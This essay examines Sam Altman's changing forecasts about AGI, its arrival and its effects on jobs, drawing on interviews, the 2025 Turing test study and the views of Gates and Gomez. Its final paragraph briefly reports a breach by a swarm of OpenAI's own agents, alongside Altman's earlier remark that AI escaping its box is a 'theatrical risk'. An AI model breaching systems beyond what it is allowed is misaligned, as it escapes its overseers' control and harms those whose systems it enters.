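Altman's forecast about jobs was about AGI, and people still disagree about whether any existing system qualifies. Employment figures therefore can't show whether he was right, but they give some idea of how the labour market is responding to systems far stronger than GPT-4.

The clearest signs of trouble are among people looking for a first job. SiliconANGLE mentions a Stanford study in which entry-level jobs were hit hardest, and a Guardian report that graduate vacancies in Britain were at their lowest in a decade. Hiring can fall for many reasons, including a weak economy, so a drop in vacancies alone doesn't show how much of the damage AI did.

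Even so, the pattern suggests that Altman's prediction that people would get on with their lives might prove wrong first for graduates, who struggle to find jobs while people who already have them can carry on much as before.

Altman has since both acknowledged and disputed fears about jobs. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*, reports that at an infrastructure conference in March 2026 he accepted that widespread anxiety about employment was partly justified. But eWeek's *Sam Altman Pushes Back on AI ‘Jobs Apocalypse’ Predictions* quotes him rejecting the "jobs apocalypse" that other AI companies talk about. Gates has become the more worried of the two. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) he argues that mass job losses are inevitable unless governments act, because AI will spread across the whole economy and leave little room for one industry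 to take in the workers another has shed. His argument points to a weakness in "we always find new things to do", since displaced workers used to find those things in parts of the economy that the new machines hadn't reached.

### How slowly companies adopt AI

Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, which sells AI models to businesses, made the best argument for Altman's side at Davos. Gomez agreed that AI would be better than people at most things "pretty soon". But he told CNBC that companies would need "decades" to integrate it fully, partly because models of that size are hard to put to use. Axios reported that week that firms also have to vet software for security and accuracy and retrain their staff, and that productivity growth may slow while they do.

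Later events give Gomez some support. According to eWeek, many employers in 2026 were under pressure to prove that AI can cut costs or raise productivity, which suggests the gains were not obvious. But companies had also begun to cite AI when they cut staff. Some may have made those cuts anyway, but if AI was the real reason, companies can cut jobs long before they have fully integrated the technology.

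Individuals have adopted AI much faster than companies. "No other technology has ever been adopted by the world this fast," Altman said on television in December 2025, according to Fortune (2025), and he said the rate of change was one of his worries. Anyone can start using a chatbot in a minute, but a company gains little until it changes who does what.

It is unclear whether AGI would face the same delay. A factory that switched from steam to electricity had to rearrange its machines, but an AI system that can read a company's documents, use its existing software and take instructions in plain English might require no more change than a new employee does. Gates makes this point in the essay that SiliconANGLE reports, saying that people had to adapt to earlier technologies, whereas AI adapts to us. Companies would still have to settle who is liable for the system's mistakes, and regulators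 would have to approve it for work such as medicine. Those obstacles could easily take years to clear, but they are a weaker reason to predict "decades" than the difficulty of running large models was in January 2024.

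## February to November 2024: two definitions of AGI and the Turing test comparison

In a second interview with Lex Fridman in March 2024, two months after Davos, Altman gave a definition of AGI that rules out a quiet arrival. When Fridman asked when humanity would build AGI, Altman called the question "very poorly formed" because people mean such different things by the term, according to Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*. He thought it made more sense to ask when a system would be able to do some particular thing than when "we fuzzily cross this one mile marker". He expected "quite capable systems" by the end of the decade, possibly sooner, that anyone seeing them in 2024 would find remarkable, but added, "Maybe we've adjusted by the time we get there."

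So far this is close to what he said at Davos, but then Fridman suggested that many experts in the 1990s would have taken even GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, for AGI. Altman answered that GPT-3.5 had changed the world's expectations but not the world. Fridman then asked whether he was looking for some major transition. "For me, that's part of what AGI implies," Altman said. He did not mean a singularity, the point at which machine-driven progress becomes too fast to predict. But he asked Fridman whether the global economy felt materially different from before GPT-4, and added, "I think you would say no."

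### Capability or effects

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by what a system can do, so a company could have AGI for years while the world carried on as before. In his answer to Fridman, Altman defined AGI partly by its effect on the world. By that standard, GPT-4 did not qualify because the economy felt the same after its release, and a much stronger system that left the economy feeling the same would not qualify either.

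Altman could reply that the two statements differ only in scale. Fridman offered the internet and Google search as examples of a major transition, and a change of that size would still be "much less than we all think" if most people expect a singularity. This would make the Davos remark, as he worded it, consistent with defining AGI by its effects, but not his later forecast at DealBook that not much might change in the first couple of years after AGI. Under that definition, those years would come before AGI.

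OpenAI has defined AGI by its abilities in its charter and by its effect in its contract with Microsoft, which reportedly sets the test at about $100 billion in profits. Altman's forecast makes sense only under a definition like the charter's, but he was moving away from such definitions because nobody could agree on them.

He had also attributed the small effects of existing AI to weak models, which undercuts the forecast because it suggests that stronger models would change more. In February 2024, an interviewer at the World Governments Summit in the United Arab Emirates told him that world-changing applications had yet to appear. According to the transcript in CEO Interviews' *Societal Misalignments Worse Than Killer Robots?* (2024), Altman agreed and blamed the technology, comparing current models to the first mobile phones, which were good for making a call and not much else. He said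 that in a decade the models "should be pretty remarkable".

In the same interview, he proposed international safety checks before anyone could deploy "a super intelligence or, you know, however you want to call an AGI". Ten months later, at DealBook, his argument depended on distinguishing AGI from superintelligence.

### The scientific-discovery test

Altman told Fridman that it would be "a huge deal" when a system could "significantly increase the rate of scientific discovery in the world". He wasn't sure this was the right definition of AGI, but it mattered to him because he believed most real economic growth comes from scientific and technological progress. This standard is a useful compromise between the two definitions because it measures an effect, but one that should appear in journals well before it affects wages.

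In *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, a Conversations with Tyler podcast interview recorded in October 2025, Altman told the economist Tyler Cowen that GPT-5 was the first model to show "a glimmer of AI doing new science". He called the results so far "very tiny things", which fall well short of a significant rise in the world's rate of discovery.

Some fields will probably pass the test before others. Discovery in mathematics is unusually easy to speed up because a proof needs no laboratory and a computer can check it. Physics is harder, and Altman imagined asking an AGI about it and being told that somebody must first build a machine and take five measurements.

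If AI sped up mathematics enormously and most people's daily lives stayed much the same, that would only weakly support Altman's forecast, because famous theorems rarely affected most people's daily lives before AI either. A similar speedup in medicine or engineering would better test the claim that society barely reacts.

Altman has since moved scientific discovery to a later stage. According to Fortune (2025), he told the German newspaper Die Welt in September 2025 that AI might plausibly make discoveries "that humans cannot make on their own" within a couple of years, and that this would start to feel like superintelligence. This is a higher bar than the one he gave Fridman, since a system could speed up science without doing anything beyond human reach. Still, the change means AGI is expected to do less, which makes it easier to say that AGI matters little. It supports Heath's complaint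 about relabelling better than the misquoted charter did.

### Stanford and Brookings, spring 2024

Altman came closest to separating the two definitions himself in a talk at Stanford University, which the university published on 1 May 2024. When the lecturer Ravi Belani reminded him that he had once defined AGI as software with the competence of a median human, Altman called that definition "too loose". He said that people who ask about the timeline really want to know "when is the world gonna be super different?", and that the answer may not be the date AGI arrives (transcript, Stanford eCorner, *The Possibilities of AI*, 2024).

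Altman said he could imagine building "PhD level intelligence in any area" and making researchers far more productive, yet detecting no change in global GDP growth for years. He found this "very strange to think about" and said it had not been his original intuition.

AI might add trillions of dollars a year to the world economy before economists could detect the change, because growth figures are noisy. Suppose world growth normally varies by about one percentage point from year to year, and AI adds a full point. The average over *n* years has a typical error of 1/√*n* points, so the extra growth would take about four years to reach twice that error and stand out. By then, the world would be producing about 4% more than it otherwise would. An extra half point would take sixteen years to stand out.

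Belani also asked what 2030 would look like if OpenAI succeeded. Altman said it would be "not that different" in some important ways, with a new set of students in the room and people still having "their human dramas", but also "super different", because everyone would have access to abundant intelligence. He expected AI, like other major technologies, to change things less than people think in the short term and more in the long term. This is much less surprising than the Davos headline, because it is a familiar rule about technology, often called Amara's law after the futurist Roy Amara.

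Altman was worried about the long-term change. He didn't know how fast society could adapt to something so new, or whether it would have time to work out a "new social contract". On Hard Fork he had treated society's inertia as a reason to expect a smaller change, but at Stanford he treated it as a danger. He was right to do so, because a society that adapts slowly is safe only while the technology also spreads slowly.

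He went further on 7 May, in an online event at the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington. He said he worried most about the "speed and magnitude" of the social and economic change AI might bring. According to the transcript, Brookings' *Shifting Geopolitics in the Age of AI* (2024), he thought people had discussed this more a year earlier, but had concluded that they worried too much when GPT-4 had no "huge detectable impact on the economy". He feared they would now not take "a massive, massive issue" seriously enough.

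Within four months, Altman drew three different lessons from the quiet after GPT-4. At Davos he took it to show how people would react to AGI, and with Fridman he took it to show that GPT-4 wasn't AGI. At Brookings he warned against taking comfort from it, which seems the soundest of the three lessons because it is the most limited claim.

### September and October: large effects, no clear moment

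In *The Intelligence Age*, the September 2024 essay in which he put superintelligence a few thousand days away, Altman expected great prosperity and thought that feats such as fixing the climate and founding a space colony would eventually become commonplace. Trencseni (2024), in *ChatGPT's critique of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's vision of the AI future*, summarises the essay as an argument that AI will transform society over the next few decades, as the latest addition to the knowledge and infrastructure that each generation inherits. Altman also wrote that most jobs would change more slowly than most people think. As in the Stanford talk, he expected the effects of AI to start slowly and eventually become enormous.

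About a week later, on 1 October, Altman again discussed when AGI arrives, while answering questions from Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, at DevDay, the company's conference for developers (Willison (2024), in *OpenAI DevDay*). Altman said OpenAI was trying to stop talking about AGI as one general thing and now used five levels: chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organisations. He put o1, a model OpenAI had just released that works through a problem before answering, at the second level. He expected agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, to feel significant without most people calling them AGI. He still considered speeding up scientific discovery "a very important part" of having AGI.

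Altman saw a "smooth exponential" between the levels and thought historians would probably never agree on where AGI began. He made a partial exception for a system better than all of OpenAI at AI research, which would feel like "some sort of important discontinuity" even if the curve was still smooth. Such a system could turn a slow takeoff into a fast one.

Altman used the phrase "whooshing by", or something very like it, in this session, a month before the podcast that made it known. He said he had always thought of the Turing test as a clear milestone, but there had been a fuzzy period, the test had whooshed by, and "no one cared". The automatic transcript from Latent Space, a podcast for AI engineers, renders the phrase as "went oosh and bye". Later in the session he predicted that agents would be "a very significant change to the way the world works", and that this would happen in a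 short time.

### The 20VC interview

The better-known version comes from 20VC, a venture capital podcast hosted by Harry Stebbings. 20VC's *Sam Altman* (2024) dates the episode to 4 November 2024, a month before DealBook. Asked about the next five years, Altman predicted "an unbelievably rapid rate of improvement in technology itself". He expected people to say that "the AGI moment came and went". He said the pace of progress would be "totally crazy", with discoveries both in AI and in the rest of science, but society would change "surprisingly little". Windows Central quotes the passage at length.

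Recall's *What Startups Will be Steamrolled by OpenAI & Where is Opportunity* (2024), a machine-generated summary of the episode, shows that Altman then forecast significant social change in the long run, though its nature and timing would be hard to predict. The headlines mostly left out this forecast, which makes his prediction sound like a claim that AGI is unimportant rather than a claim about the first few years.

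His example was the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by text conversation. The argument runs as follows:

1. Five years earlier, most people would have said that computers were not going to pass the test.
2. If they had known that computers would pass, they would have expected society to change dramatically.
3. Computers did pass, "roughly speaking", and society changed little. The milestone went "whooshing by".
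4. AGI is another famous milestone, so it will probably go by in the same way.

The first two steps are plausible, and they show that people are bad at guessing what a milestone will mean. The fourth step is the weakest. Alan Turing proposed his test in 1950 to approach the question of whether machines can think. Passing it requires a machine to seem human for a few minutes, which few employers would pay for. The charter's version of AGI requires a machine to outperform people at most of the work employers pay for. A company can ignore a machine that only passes the Turing test without losing anything, but if it ignores AGI, it may lose its customers to a cheaper rival.

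The third step has a timing problem because Altman was speaking less than two years after ChatGPT came out, and important technologies often take much longer to show their effects. According to Recall's summary, he called comparisons with earlier technological revolutions a bad habit, but then offered the transistor as the best one for AI, because it spread through every industry and raised the whole economy until people stopped noticing it. Two years after its invention, the transistor would have seemed like just a better part for radios, and in 1987, forty years after, the economist Robert Solow could still remark that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

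### Had computers passed the test?

"Roughly speaking" was a fair qualification in November 2024. That May, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, had published an experiment in which judges talked to one partner at a time. The judges took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time and correctly identified real humans 67% of the time. Turing's version is harder for a machine to pass because the judge questions a person and a machine side by side and has to choose between them.

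Jones and Bergen ran that harder version in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), a randomised, preregistered study with 284 participants, some students and the others recruited online. Each judge held two text conversations at once for five minutes, one with a person and one with a machine, and then said which was the person. A judge guessing at random would pick the machine half the time.

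| System | How often judges took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to play a character | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, told to play a character | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, without a character | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, without a character | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without a character | 21% |

The character was a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang. When told to play this character, GPT-4.5 convinced judges it was human more often than the real people did. It failed without those instructions. GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT when Altman spoke to Stebbings, did slightly worse than a program from the 1960s. The first clear pass of Turing's version therefore came after the interview.

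This helps Altman's argument in one respect. When computers passed the test depends on the rules, and on Conversations with Tyler he said that GPT-3, from 2020, gave the first glimmer of "the spiritual Turing test getting passed". If people can place the milestone anywhere between 2020 and 2025, it is unsurprising that nobody celebrated it, and AGI may well arrive without a clear date too. But the lack of a clear date also makes it hard to say how society responded afterwards. Those years include the release of ChatGPT and the rush to ban it in schools, so the claim that society changed little is true only compared with some very dramatic expectations.

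### The forecast since 2024

Altman repeated the forecast through 2025, but in 2026 he began to sound less calm. In an October 2025 interview with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, he said that AGI "will go whooshing by" and "it won't actually be the singularity", because people and societies adapt better than we think (Windows Central). In November, Business Today's *We've crossed a major threshold* (2025) reported him using the Turing test again to argue that daily life would stay fairly stable, alongside OpenAI's expectation of small AI discoveries in 2026 and major ones by 2028. By the end of the year he was speaking of AGI as already past, proposing on the Big Technology Podcast that everyone agree it "kinda went whooshing by" (Windows Central). In July 2026 Fortune (2026) still described him as seeing a transformation that begins while daily life seems normal. But he has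 also reportedly compared the present with the start of Covid, when life seemed normal shortly before it changed for almost everyone. In September he said that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody" and that "we are just sailing in unknown waters", according to Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026). OpenAI was then under scrutiny for a breach by a swarm of its own agents. Altman had called an AI escaping its box a "theatrical risk" when Fridman asked him about it in March 2024.
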